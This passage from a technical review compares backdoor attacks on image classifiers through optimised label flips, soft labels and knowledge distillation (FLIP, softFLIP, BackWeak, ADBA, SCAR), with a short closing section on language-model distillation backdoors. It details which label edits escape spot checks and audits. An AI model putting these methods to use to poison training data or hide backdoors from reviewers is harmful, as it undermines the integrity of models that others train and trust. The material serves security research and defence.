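FLIP clearly fails with the three-pixel trigger. Jha and colleagues note that this trigger alters the image least of the three and is hard to plant through labels alone, but they don't test why. The stripes example suggests the reason may be that labels can only add and subtract features that clean images already have, and photographs of trucks probably contain little like three oddly coloured dots in fixed places. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger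 Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they couldn't get FLIP to work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They similarly suspect that such plain greyscale images can't be combined into a wave pattern.

FLIP is also less effective on harder datasets. With 1,500 flips and the wave trigger, attack success was 95.2% on CIFAR-100 but 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Dey and Islam independently reproduced the CIFAR-10 result. They trained three models on the 1,500 flipped labels that the FLIP researchers had released and measured 99.7% attack success. They then ran the optimisation themselves for three other pairs of classes and measured 99.4% success for cars labelled as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. A clean model already classifies 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, so the 94.7% figure slightly overstates the effect of the attack. A patch in one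 corner reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% for the published four patches, but this is not a failed replication because the trigger was different.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.7% on average, but by 13.3% on the source class, the one the attacker wants misclassified. Each class is a tenth of the test set, so the source class accounts for more than three quarters of the total loss. A user who checks accuracy class by class would be much more likely to notice the drop than one who checks only overall accuracy.

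### What the attacker has to know

For all the results in the table, the attacker knows the user's training images and network architecture, but not the random starting weights or the order of the batches.

The expert's architecture doesn't have to match that of the attacked network, at least when the two are similar. Labels computed with a ResNet-18 expert gave 95.2% attack success on a ResNet-32 with 1,500 flips, compared with 99.8% for a ResNet-32 expert. The mismatch helped when attacking a ResNet-18, where ResNet-32 labels reached 98.0% and ResNet-18 labels reached 82.4%. On VGG-19, an older and much larger design, ResNet-32 labels gave 63.0% and VGG-19 labels gave 69.5%, so the lower success there is mostly because VGG-19 is harder to attack, not because of the mismatch.

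FLIP works less well on very different architectures, but reports disagree about how much less. Jha and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on ResNet-32 labels, and measured 40.2%. Xu and colleagues report 3.4% on a vision transformer and conclude that FLIP fails on every architecture unlike the expert's. Their test was harder because they put the trigger on images from all classes other than the target. That alone can't explain such a low figure, since FLIP still reached 95.6% in Jha and colleagues' own all-class test with matching networks. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and may have put less effort into making FLIP perform well. Transfer between ResNets seems reliable, but an attacker who knows nothing about the user's network can't rely on FLIP.

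Missing training data weakens the attack more. Jha and colleagues gave the attacker a random part of the training set, while the user trained on the full set. With 1,500 label flips, the attack success rate was 98.5% when the attacker had 80% of the images, 92.4% at 60%, 74.1% at 40% and 21.8% at 20%.

The last figure is no better than the 23.0% from relabelling random trucks, partly because a fifth of the data contains only about 1,000 trucks. An attacker with 1,500 flips runs out of trucks and has almost no choice about which to flip. With only 300 flips the attacker could still choose among them, yet attack success fell from 54.9% with full knowledge to 7.2%, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. The best images to flip may be rare, in which case an attacker who sees a fifth of the data will miss most of them.

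### Earlier and later methods

Most of FLIP's parts come from earlier work. Trajectory matching comes from dataset distillation, where it was used to design synthetic examples. Bohdal and colleagues' letters with Japanese labels belong to the same field. Jha and colleagues identify Witches' Brew, a 2020 method, as the closest predecessor in data poisoning. It also matches gradients, but it alters training images instead of labels, and it aims to make the model misclassify one particular image.

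Before turning to trajectory matching, Jha and colleagues replaced the user's training with kernel regression, using the neural tangent kernel, so that they could compute a solution to the inner problem. Hayase and Oh, two of the three FLIP researchers, had used a similar approach to design poisoned images. For labels, the running time grew with the square of the number of classes, and Jha's team could apply the method only to two-class problems.

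There seems to be no direct successor that optimises class probabilities to plant a backdoor, but several later methods address related problems. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses the nested formulation again for regression, where the target is a number. In its poisoning example, the attacker shifts the targets of real data points by up to a fixed total amount to make the trained model as inaccurate as possible. The model also became less accurate on test data that the attacker hadn't optimised against. The example used only 100 training points, and the attack has no trigger.

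Xu and colleagues search for a trigger that occurs naturally in some of the images, such as a colour cast, rather than fixing a trigger and searching for labels. They then relabel the images that show it most strongly. Changing 0.5% of the labels outside the target class gave 97.9% attack success on CIFAR-10, with less than a 1% loss of clean accuracy. The attacker is limited to triggers already present in the data and needs a generative model to apply them to new images.

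The full derivative can now be computed too. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm saves only a few of the model's states and reruns parts of training to recover the rest, which makes exact metagradients possible for models with billions of parameters. They used it to poison CIFAR-10 and cut a model's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) applies metagradients to language models. It trains a text generator to rephrase Wikipedia articles so that ordinary further training on the rephrased text leaves a QR code in another model's output weights. Neither paper optimises soft labels for a backdoor, but the same tools could in principle do so. The attacker could then optimise for the finished model directly instead of relying on it to stay close to an expert's path.

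## Are optimised soft labels stronger and harder to notice than flips?

softFLIP skips FLIP's rounding step, so it needs a supplier who can return whole vectors. Jha and colleagues built it for distillation, where their ordinary backdoored teacher had failed. On CIFAR-10, softFLIP is clearly stronger than label flips against one of the two networks they tried, but not against the other. Whether it is also harder to notice depends on how the attacker mixes two labels, and the paper describes that step in two ways.

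### The true-label weight

In the main text, the attacker takes the optimised soft label for each image and mixes it with the correct hard label:

returned label = α · (true label) + (1 − α) · (optimised soft label)

The parameter α is the weight given to the true label. When α is 0, the user receives the optimised label unchanged, and when α is 1, the user receives a clean label. Like the number of flips in FLIP, α controls the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy.

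Suppose there are only three classes, and the optimisation gives a truck the label 0.005 truck, 0.990 deer and 0.005 horse. If the true label has a weight α of 0.8, the user receives 0.801 truck, 0.198 deer and 0.001 horse. The probability mass moved on any image is at most 1 − α, which is 0.2 here.

### Soft labels and their rounded versions

Jha and colleagues also tested a version of softFLIP that rounds the soft labels to hard ones. The table gives their results for the wave trigger. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent, averaged over ten trained models. Without tampering, clean accuracy is 92.38% for ResNet-32 and 94.09% for ResNet-18.

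| True-label weight | ResNet-32, soft | ResNet-32, rounded | ResNet-18, soft | ResNet-18, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.04 / 100 | 89.82 / 100 | 92.97 / 98.7 | 92.59 / 95.2 |
| 0.2 | 90.08 / 100 | 89.78 / 99.9 | 92.92 / 97.3 | 92.82 / 92.6 |
| 0.4 | 90.11 / 100 | 90.00 / 99.9 | 93.13 / 96.0 | 92.87 / 89.7 |
| 0.6 | 90.45 / 99.9 | 90.25 / 99.9 | 93.25 / 95.6 | 93.25 / 90.0 |
| 0.8 | 91.02 / 99.0 | 91.08 / 99.0 | 93.67 / 86.1 | 93.56 / 57.3 |
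| 0.9 | 91.95 / 25.3 | 92.21 / 29.2 | 93.91 / 33.6 | 94.12 / 3.9 |

On ResNet-18, soft labels are much more effective than rounded labels at the higher weights. At 0.8, they give 86.1% attack success against 57.3%, with slightly better clean accuracy. At 0.9, the success rates are 33.6% and 3.9%. The standard errors are between 0.4 and 4.9 points, so variation between training runs can't explain gaps of almost 30 points. However, all ten models learned from one combined set of labels, so the standard errors don't include variation from computing that set.

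On ResNet-32, soft and rounded labels perform almost equally. At a weight of 0.9, the rounded labels are 3.9 points ahead, which is within the error. Results are similar for the other triggers. With corner patches, both kinds of label give attack success of at least 99.3% in every case. The soft labels keep about a point more clean accuracy at a weight of 0.2, and the rounded ones keep 0.4 points more at 0.9. With the three-pixel trigger, on which FLIP failed, the optimised soft labels give only 44.5% when sent unmixed, against 42.1% after rounding. Soft labels therefore don't make an attack succeed when its trigger has no counterpart in the clean images.

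Jha and colleagues don't explain why the networks differ. ResNet-18 can learn a backdoor from hard flips, since flips computed with a ResNet-32 expert reached 98.0% attack success on it. This counts against the idea that ResNet-18, with about 11.4 million weights to ResNet-32's 0.5 million, resists flips because it has room to memorise a few hundred of them as exceptions, which would be harder with small edits spread over many images. Labels from ResNet-18 experts may instead lose more of their effect when the attacker rounds them. Hard labels from a ResNet-32 expert still fall well short of soft ones at similar clean accuracy. With 500 such flips, ResNet-18 showed 60.0% attack success at 93.56% clean accuracy, compared with 86.1% at 93.67% for softFLIP.

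### softFLIP against FLIP

A FLIP attacker can choose the number of flips freely, so the rounded version isn't quite the right baseline for softFLIP. A fairer comparison allows both attackers the same maximum loss of clean accuracy. The next table uses a maximum of one percentage point, roughly the limit that Hershkovitz gives for a stealthy attack, and shows the highest attack success that Jha and colleagues measured within it.

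| Network and trigger | FLIP | softFLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, wave | 49.0% (500 flips) | 96.0% (weight 0.4) |
| ResNet-32, wave | 87.2% (500 flips) | 25.3% (weight 0.9) |
| ResNet-32, corner patches | 99.6% (500 flips) | none within budget |
| ResNet-32, three pixels | 6.0% (300 flips) | 5.1% (weight 0.8) |

softFLIP wins decisively in the first row and in no other. On ResNet-32 with the wave trigger, 300 flips beat a true-label weight of 0.9 on both measures at once, with 54.9% attack success at 92.09% clean accuracy.

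The table slightly understates softFLIP's performance because the tested weights are far apart. On ResNet-32, attack success drops from 99.0% to 25.3% as the weight rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and a weight of 0.85 might have done well within the budget. With corner patches, softFLIP still succeeded every time at 0.9, so a higher weight would probably have kept the backdoor and reduced accuracy less. The results don't support a general claim that soft labels beat flips. Jha and colleagues' plot of softFLIP ahead of FLIP uses ResNet-18 and the wave trigger, the only combination with a clear gain.

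This is roughly what the gradient argument predicts. Soft labels help an attacker who needs to hit a precise target, but a hard label is the best choice for pushing as hard as possible in one direction. Attackers who only want to do damage can therefore use hard labels even when they are free to send any vector. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) proposes attacks in which malicious participants assign a probability of 1 to a single wrong class.

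By the same argument, the advantage of soft labels should grow with the number of classes. The softFLIP results can't test this because they cover only CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Jha and colleagues say they demonstrate softFLIP on a pretrained vision transformer, but the experiment they point to counts flipped labels, so it is evidence about FLIP rather than softFLIP.

### Two readings of the recipe

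Because the formula above mixes probabilities, the true class receives at least α, so it is the top class on every image when α is above 0.5. This would make the poisoning hard to spot by eye, because a backdoor with 99.0% success would come from a dataset in which every label gives the correct class the highest probability.

The rounded results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the top class is always correct. If it were, rounding each vector to its top class would produce a clean dataset, and attack success at weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 should be close to zero. On ResNet-32, it was 99.9%, 99.0% and 29.2%.

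In an appendix, Jha and colleagues describe the step differently. They compute several sets of labels, average the logits for each image, and interpolate those averages with the true labels. If this means they mix logits before applying the softmax, a wrong class can keep the highest probability even when the true label has a high weight. For the truck in the example, deer leads truck by 5.3 in the optimised logits. A true-label weight of 0.8 shrinks that lead to 1.06 and adds 0.8 to the truck logit, so deer still leads by 0.26. The user receives roughly 0.36 truck, 0.47 deer and 0.16 horse.

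Under this reading, a wrong class stays on top if its lead over the true class exceeds α/(1 − α), which is 4 at a weight of 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. FLIP uses this same lead as its score for choosing which labels to flip. Rounded softFLIP would then be equivalent to FLIP, with fewer flips as the weight rises.

The numbers for ResNet-32 and the wave trigger fit that account well:

- At a weight of 0, the rounded labels give 89.82% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, close to FLIP with 1,500 flips (89.87% and 99.8%).
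- At 0.8, they give 91.08% and 99.0%, which falls between 500 and 1,000 flips.
- At 0.9, they give 92.21% and 29.2%, which falls between 150 and 300.

The logit reading also has a problem, because the same appendix defines softFLIP as a mix with a vector of probabilities, in which a weight of 1 gives the clean label. If the true label entered the mix as a plain vector of logits, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the softmax at a weight of 1 would give the true class only 0.23 in a ten-class problem. The reading works if the true label enters as a much larger logit, which is plausible because Jha and colleagues start their optimisation from true labels scaled up in this way. A wrong class would then need a different lead, but the rounded labels would still behave like FLIP with a varying number of flips.

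Alternatively, they may have rounded the optimised labels first and mixed in the true labels afterwards. A truck relabelled as deer would then have 0.8 on truck and 0.2 on deer, so its top class would be correct. But this doesn't fit their description of the rounded version, in which all poisoned labels are one-hot.

The released code would show which formula the paper used. From the text and results alone, mixing logits fits the rounded version better, but neither formula fits all the evidence. If the soft version also mixes logits, several hundred images probably have a wrong top class at a weight of 0.8, and softFLIP is about as easy to detect by inspection as FLIP.

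If softFLIP instead mixes probabilities, its results are more remarkable than the paper suggests. With corner patches at a weight of 0.9, every true class would keep a probability of at least 0.9, yet the student would lose about 1.7 points of clean accuracy and classify every triggered truck as a deer. Taking a tenth off the true class isn't harmful in itself. Label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with equal probabilities for all classes, does something similar, and *Partner in Crime* lists it among techniques that help models generalise. The damage would therefore have to come entirely from how the attacker coordinates the edits.

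The user's own settings would also weaken an attack that used probability mixing. A user who distils at a temperature of 1 and weights the supplied vectors and true labels equally in the loss halves every edit, so vectors mixed at 0.8 act like vectors mixed at 0.9. According to the first table, attack success would drop from 99.0% to 25.3% on ResNet-32 and from 86.1% to 33.6% on ResNet-18. An attacker who expected this could restore the original effect by sending vectors mixed at 0.6.

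Independent evidence shows that edits can matter a great deal without changing any top class, so a vector with the right top class isn't necessarily harmless. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a way for model owners to stop others from distilling their models by altering the returned probabilities while keeping the top class the same. A check of two sets of 50,000 queries found no case where the top class changed. Students trained on the altered outputs lost 17.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points on CIFAR-10. This is general damage and not a backdoor, so it doesn't settle what softFLIP can do.

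### Which checks would a small edit pass?

Suppose an attacker does manage to plant a backdoor with small edits that move at most 0.2 of the probability on any image and leave every top class correct. Whether the user notices these edits depends on what they check.

**Spot checks of the top class** give soft edits their clearest advantage. The edits leave every top class correct, so a reviewer who compares class names with pictures will find nothing, however many they examine. Hard flips are much easier to find this way. With the 1,500 FLIP labels that Dey and Islam examined, a random sample of 100 labels has a 95% chance of containing at least one flip. A reviewer might blame a few errors on careless annotation, but the errors are also concentrated. About one in five images labelled "deer" shows something else, usually a truck. With only 300 flips, which were enough for the corner patches,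 the chance that a sample of 100 contains one falls to 45%.

Soft edits are also harder to notice than flips because they don't change the class counts if every top class is correct. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. After the 1,500 flips, between 6,006 and 6,209 images are labelled "deer" and between 3,703 and 3,906 are labelled "truck". In their attack on dogs, Dey and Islam found that 1,499 of the 1,500 flipped labels were "cat", so the count for cats would be about 6,500. Anyone who knows that the classes are balanced would notice, but a user with freshly collected images may not know what the counts should be.

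The user can also check soft labels by adding up the probabilities for each class. If the attacker moves 0.2 to deer on 1,209 images, the deer total rises by about 242. A clean teacher trained on the same images should give a total close to 5,000, because training stops shifting the bias of the deer logit only when the predictions and labels for deer have the same sum. An excess of 242 would therefore stand out, but it would be much weaker evidence of poisoning if the teacher had learned from other data or the supplier had raised the temperature. The attacker could also cancel the excess by taking 0.05 off the deer probability of each real deer image, though it is unknown how much this would weaken the backdoor.

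**Average confidence** is the mean of the largest probability in each vector, and flips evade this check better than soft edits do. A flipped hard label has a confidence of 1, like every other hard label. A soft edit lowers confidence, and how visible this is depends on the unedited outputs. The teachers in *ADS-C* were so overconfident that their vectors were almost one-hot. Among such labels, a truck with 0.80 on its true class is conspicuous. The edits could still be hard to see in the average, because lowering confidence by 0.2 on 1,209 images lowers the mean over 50,000 by only 0.005. Sorting the vectors by confidence would reveal more than averaging them. If the user expects soft vectors, for instance because the supplier uses label smoothing or a high temperature, a small edit should go unnoticed with either method.

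**Comparing labels with a trusted model's predictions** easily catches flips, at least when the model has never seen the suspect labels. Label audits build on this comparison. A trusted model gives a typical truck almost no probability of being a deer, so a truck label that puts all its probability on deer contradicts the model's prediction. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 is weaker evidence of poisoning, because two unpoisoned models can also disagree by that much on an unclear image.

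Averaging over many images makes the comparison much more sensitive. If honest disagreement about the deer entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 per truck, the mean over 5,000 trucks has a standard error of 0.0014, so an average shift of 0.01 would be about seven standard errors. That still wouldn't prove an attack, since an honest teacher may also rate trucks in general as slightly more deer-like. An attack also need not shift the average. In the earlier two-truck example, the changes to the ribbed and smooth trucks cancelled out, so only someone who compared ribbed trucks with smooth ones would have seen a difference.

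### The cost of editing everything

Small edits are harder to notice on any single image, but softFLIP may spread them across the whole dataset. FLIP's headline attack changes only 2% of the labels. softFLIP may alter all of them, because Jha and colleagues optimise over the whole training set and start from labels that are already slightly soft. For example, if the true class starts with a logit of 5 and the other nine with 0, the true class has a starting probability of 0.94 rather than 1. They don't report the size of the edits, so it isn't clear how many images have meaningfully different labels. At a weight of 0.8, the edits could move a total probability mass of at most 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the flips.

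To edit every label, an attacker needs control over all of them, which a supplier has and a crowd worker doesn't. Any sample of the labels then contains evidence of the attack. Ten labels drawn at random after a FLIP attack with 1,000 flips have only an 18% chance of including a flip, whereas ten softFLIP vectors could all be altered. This evidence helps a user only if they know what the unaltered vectors would have been.

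An attacker could try to confine the edits to fewer images. Jha and colleagues tested a penalty on changed labels that was meant to do something similar, but they measured its effect only on hard flips.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often any of these checks catches a soft edit, although a more thorough search might turn up a study. Dey and Islam leave out the distillation scenario and list soft labels among the things they didn't test. Jha and colleagues advise people who distil shared models to use a defence called SPECTRE, but the experiments they cite for this used hard flips. *Partner in Crime* claims that its soft labels keep the attack stealthy, but those labels belong to the attacker's own training data, which the server in federated learning never sees, so the claim doesn't show whether an edited vector would survive inspection.

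## Does a backdoored teacher pass its backdoor to the student?

A backdoored teacher usually doesn't pass its backdoor to a student that trains only on clean inputs. A teacher trained on triggered images with the attacker's label responds to the trigger, but its students typically don't. The exceptions matter to anyone who downloads a teacher, because in most of them the teacher's publisher can attack a student without anyone editing the teacher's outputs.

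### The usual failure

Jha and colleagues tested a backdoored teacher on CIFAR-10. It had 93.91% clean accuracy and assigned 99.9% of triggered images to the attacker's class. A student that learned from its outputs on clean images reached 94.39% clean accuracy but only 0.20% attack success. Untampered models reach up to 0.3%, so the student shows no sign of the backdoor.

The introduction to the same paper gives slightly different figures, with the teacher at 93.86% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success, and the student at 92.54% and 0.2%. The earlier figures appear next to results for ResNet-18, and 94.39% is close to that network's accuracy on untampered hard labels (94.09%). The paper doesn't name the network used for the introduction's figures, but they may come from a smaller student, since 92.54% is closer to ResNet-32's 92.38%. The backdoor fails to transfer in both cases.

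Backdoors also failed to transfer with larger images and a range of triggers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted backdoors in ImageNet teachers with four common triggers: a patch, a blended-in pattern, a fake reflection and a slight warping of the image. Attack success was at least 97.7% in every ResNet-50 teacher and at most 0.8% in the ResNet-18 students. Three of the students had attack success of about 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

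### Why ordinary backdoors stay behind

Distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on the transfer set, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the soft labels of images in that set. If a backdoored teacher and a clean teacher gave exactly the same soft labels for every image in the transfer set and differed only on triggered images, they would produce the same student at any temperature, because the student's training would be identical.

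An ordinary backdoored teacher comes close to this. Its trigger is an artificial pattern that clean photographs don't contain, and a large network can learn to respond to it with hardly any change to its other outputs. Lee and colleagues call the problem "support mismatch" (a dataset's support is the range of inputs it covers). The argument is weaker for distillation without real data, because generated inputs may happen to resemble the trigger.

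This is why researchers came to see distillation as a defence. Jha and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Yoshida and Fujino. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the defence works. The defender trains a teacher on a large dataset of uncertain origin, distils it on a smaller dataset that they trust, and uses only the student. The student is more accurate than a model trained on the trusted data alone. Liu and colleagues found that existing backdoors had an average success rate of 1.4% after distillation.

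However, using trusted data guarantees only that nobody has added the trigger. The data may still contain something similar to the trigger by chance, and the teacher may produce abnormal outputs on it.

### Triggers that clean data already contain

An attacker who can't add a trigger to the transfer set can choose one that is already there. INK uses the variance of an image's greyscale pixels, which is a measure of contrast:

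V(x) = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ (gᵢ − m)²

Here gᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, m is the average brightness and n is the number of pixels. A photo of a zebra in bright sunlight has a higher variance than one of a ship in fog. In one version of the attack, the attacker relabels training images whose variance is above a threshold, and the teacher learns to put high-contrast images in the attacker's class. The teacher does the same with high-contrast images in the trusted transfer set, and the student learns the rule from their soft labels. To use the backdoor, the attacker raises the variance of an image by an amount people don't notice.

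Liu and colleagues report more than 98% attack success after distillation. The trigger depends on an image's variance, which flipping doesn't change and mild noise barely changes, so common ways of augmenting training images don't remove it.

Lee and colleagues automated the choice of trigger with a method called Discover-and-Relabel (DAR). It searches clean images for a pattern that a chosen fraction of them roughly share, then relabels only those images. One version searches a small patch in the corner, and the other searches the image's coarse light-and-dark structure (its low spatial frequencies). Under the conditions in which the four ordinary triggers failed, attack success in the students was between 94.8% and 99.0%. Lee and colleagues write that it was above 96% throughout, but one of the four results is 94.83%.

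Measurements inside the networks fit the coverage explanation. Lee and colleagues ranked the channels, a network's individual feature detectors, by how active they are on clean images. The eight channels most associated with each ordinary trigger had an average rank between the 1st and 22nd percentiles. For the two DAR triggers, the average ranks in the teacher were at the 52nd and 56th percentiles.

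Ordinary images set off natural triggers by accident, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. DAR relabels 5% of the training images in the patch version and 3% in the frequency version. If the same shares of test images have the pattern and get the attacker's class, a ResNet-50 with 76.7% accuracy should lose about 3.8 and 2.3 points respectively. The measured losses were 3.6 and 2.1 points, so accidental triggering could explain nearly all the damage. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the attacker's class would come up between 1,500 and 2,500 times instead of about 50, so a user who counted the teacher's predictions would notice.

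Lee and colleagues also varied the transfer set. Students distilled on COCO, a different collection of photographs, still had 100% attack success. With computer-generated images, attack success was 94.8% for the patch version and 100% for the frequency version, even though these students classified only about 15% of clean images correctly.

In another test, the transfer set was a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Attack success was at least 94.7% when the subset included the attacker's class and zero when it didn't. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage controls transfer, but the result is hard to interpret. DAR selects images by pattern, not by class, so most images with the pattern should still have been in the transfer set. Leaving out the attacker's class removed every ordinary example of it, and perhaps anything that would train the student to predict it. A better test would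 keep the class and remove the images with the pattern.

### Shifting the outputs on clean images

The transfer set doesn't need to contain the trigger if the backdoor changes how the teacher labels ordinary images. Wang and Zhao designed BackWeak to create such a backdoor. They train a clean teacher and then fine-tune it on triggered images in very small steps. They suppose that small steps make the network adapt the features it already uses for ordinary images, whereas large steps let it learn the trigger as an isolated special case. The teacher's soft labels on ordinary images then shift slightly, and the student learns from the shift.

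The size of the steps determined the outcome. The table gives results in percent for a ResNet-34 teacher and a MobileNet-V2 student on CIFAR-10.

| Fine-tuning step size, compared with original training | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's attack success | Student's attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 91.17 | 100 | 3.64 |
| One tenth | 89.52 | 100 | 33.52 |
| One hundredth | 87.17 | 99.87 | 97.43 |

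All three teachers respond to the trigger almost every time, so a teacher's attack success doesn't predict what its students will inherit. At the smallest step size shown, the teacher lost about 3.5 points of clean accuracy compared with an untampered one. The student lost 0.6 points, probably because it also trained on true labels.

The victim's distillation settings also affect the attack's success rate. When the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.1 in the student's loss, the attack succeeded 18.5% of the time. This rose to 97.4% at a weight of 0.5 and 99.5% at 0.9. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 21.1% to 96.0%. The temperature result supports Wang and Zhao's explanation, because a higher temperature magnifies the small probabilities that would hide a slight shift. The student with a weight of 0.1 was no less accurate than the others, so a cautious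 user in this experiment could have avoided most of the risk by choosing a low weight. Users who need distillation to make a small model accurate may not have that option.

A BackWeak teacher may produce labels like those FLIP's optimisation searches for. In the earlier two-truck example, a clean image that faintly resembled the trigger had slightly more probability on the attacker's class. A network that uses the same features for the trigger and ordinary images could produce such labels on its own. This is conjecture, but it would explain how the student learns about a trigger it never sees.

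BackWeak was less reliable on ImageNet-50, a 50-class subset of ImageNet, where attack success ranged from 69.7% to 81.4% across three student designs. When Wang and Zhao distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher on a different dataset, CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures, attack success rose slightly.

Unlike softFLIP, these results show that a publisher can find weights whose unedited outputs pass a backdoor to a student trained on images the publisher has never seen. In the main experiments, though, the attacker and the victim each had half of the same dataset, and a real publisher may not be able to match the victim's data so closely.

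### Triggers that work on any model

Earlier attacks on distillation simulated it in advance. In ADBA, which Ge and colleagues presented in 2021, the attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and optimises the trigger during this simulated distillation. SCAR, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, also uses a stand-in student, but its trigger is meant to work only in the student, so that a user who tests the teacher with the trigger finds nothing wrong. SCAR needs a lot of computing time, which Wang and Zhao put at 20.75 hours on a high-end graphics card for one CIFAR-10 teacher.

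They object that much of these attacks' apparent success isn't transfer, because the triggers fool even untampered models. An attacker who optimises a pattern until it pushes images into one class can end up with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images.

Wang and Zhao checked this by applying each trigger to models without any backdoor. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent. The untampered students learned from an untampered teacher.

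| Model | ADBA trigger, untampered | ADBA trigger, attacked | BackWeak trigger, untampered | BackWeak trigger, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 (teacher) | 94.4 | 97.6 | 4.9 | 100.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 (student) | 95.6 | 91.6 | 3.7 | 97.5 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 (student) | 95.3 | 94.3 | 3.4 | 93.1 |
| DenseNet-121 (student) | 96.4 | 95.6 | 3.6 | 99.2 |

The ADBA trigger worked slightly better on students of the clean teacher than on students of the backdoored one, so the planted backdoor added nothing measurable. BackWeak's trigger, by contrast, had almost no effect without the attack. BackWeak also worked with a plain, unoptimised white square as the trigger. The square barely affected an untampered teacher but reached 75.3% attack success on a student trained on the backdoored teacher's outputs, so that student must have inherited something from its teacher.

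On ImageNet-50, the objection doesn't explain ADBA's results. Untampered models put only about 1% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class, while the attacked students put between 54% and 62% there. But the attack also cut the teacher's clean accuracy from 74.1% to 27.3%, and the students' from about 76% to between 52% and 54%. In the student with 62.0% attack success, adding the trigger raised the share of images in the attacker's class by only 17.8 points. That student must therefore have put roughly 45% of clean images in that class, so most of what it inherited was a general bias towards the class rather than a response to the trigger.

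Wang and Zhao also weakened the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10 until it no longer affected clean models, and attack success in the student fell to 6.7%. This test is less convincing because attack success in the teacher also fell, to 8.1%, which left almost no backdoor to transfer. With a trigger of intermediate strength, the student's attack success was 76.2%, while the effect on a clean teacher corresponds to about 61%. The difference could be real transfer, or an untampered student might have been more susceptible to the trigger than the clean teacher.

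Wang and Zhao built a simplified version of SCAR without the simulated distillation. They optimised a trigger against clean models and then trained the teacher to ignore it. With the strongest trigger, attack success was 1.5% in the teacher and 87.1% in the student, which is the pattern SCAR aims for. But the same trigger also raised the share of images that a clean teacher put in the attacker's class by 89.8 percentage points. The student may therefore be responding to the trigger as any normal model would, while the teacher has learned to resist it. When Wang and Zhao substituted BackWeak's trigger, attack success in the student fell to 2.2%. They add that the SCAR paper's own tests support this explanation, since the attack failed there when the trigger was a plain patch.

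The case against ADBA on CIFAR-10 is fairly strong, although it rests on a reimplementation because the original code isn't public. Wang and Zhao also used a fainter trigger than any in the original paper. That makes its effect on untampered CIFAR-10 models more striking, but it may have put ADBA at a disadvantage on ImageNet-50. The case against SCAR is weaker because the simplified version omits the simulated distillation, the part whose value is in dispute. That version shows that an adversarial trigger can reproduce SCAR's results, but the full method might also work with a weaker trigger.

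The two effects also can't always be separated. Wang and Zhao let BackWeak's trigger have a stronger effect on clean ImageNet-50 models, so that it raised the share of images classified as the attacker's class by 21.3 percentage points instead of 6.7. Attack success in the student then rose from 42.8% to 88.8%. The student is vulnerable in either case, but choosing a trustworthy teacher only prevents an inherited backdoor and doesn't protect against a pattern that works on every model.

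### A clean teacher with a poisoned transfer set

A student can also acquire a backdoor from a teacher that doesn't have one. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who leaves the teacher alone and adds images to the transfer set. The attacker only has to get images into a dataset that the victim scrapes from the web or obtains from someone else, and doesn't need any of the four positions of access described earlier.

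Ordinary poisoning works poorly when the student learns from a clean teacher. If the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of deer and labels them "frog", the teacher still classifies them as deer, and its soft labels counteract the false hard labels. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, this attack succeeded close to 100% of the time when the student trained only on hard labels, but almost never when it trained only on the teacher's outputs.

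They therefore gave each deer picture a subtle perturbation that made the clean teacher classify it as a frog, and added a small white square as the trigger. The teacher's soft label then favoured "frog", and the student learned to associate the square with frogs. In the final test, the deer pictures had the square but no perturbation. With the most effective perturbations, students classified 99% to 100% of them as frogs, compared with 3% to 4% for students distilled on clean data. The result was the same when the student trained only on the clean teacher's soft labels, without hard labels.

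Some perturbations worked much less well, and one well-known method gave only 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the student learns whichever cue is more reliable, so if the perturbation is more reliable than the square, the square has little effect on its own.

In the main experiments, the attacker added as many poisoned pictures as there were deer in the training set. Replacing 10% of the deer pictures (500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) still gave about 75% attack success. But these students had clean accuracies of roughly 75% to 82%, well below the roughly 90% in the BackWeak experiments, so the results may not hold for better-trained models.

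Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on ten ImageNet classes. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like Chihuahuas to people but the teacher classifies as Egyptian cats. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on a ResNet student, compared with 7% on one distilled on clean data. For a transformer student with the same kind of teacher, the success rate was 98%, but the clean baseline was 39%, so the poisoning accounts for about 59 points.

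### Language models

A language model's soft label gives a probability to every possible next token, and distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities throughout a text. The transfer set is usually a collection of instructions, and the teacher generates the responses.

ATBA (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adapts ADBA's stand-in student to text. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) write in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that ATBA applies to text classification and assumes the attacker knows the distillation data. Wang and Zhao ran their control only on image attacks, so their results don't show whether ATBA's triggers also work on clean models.

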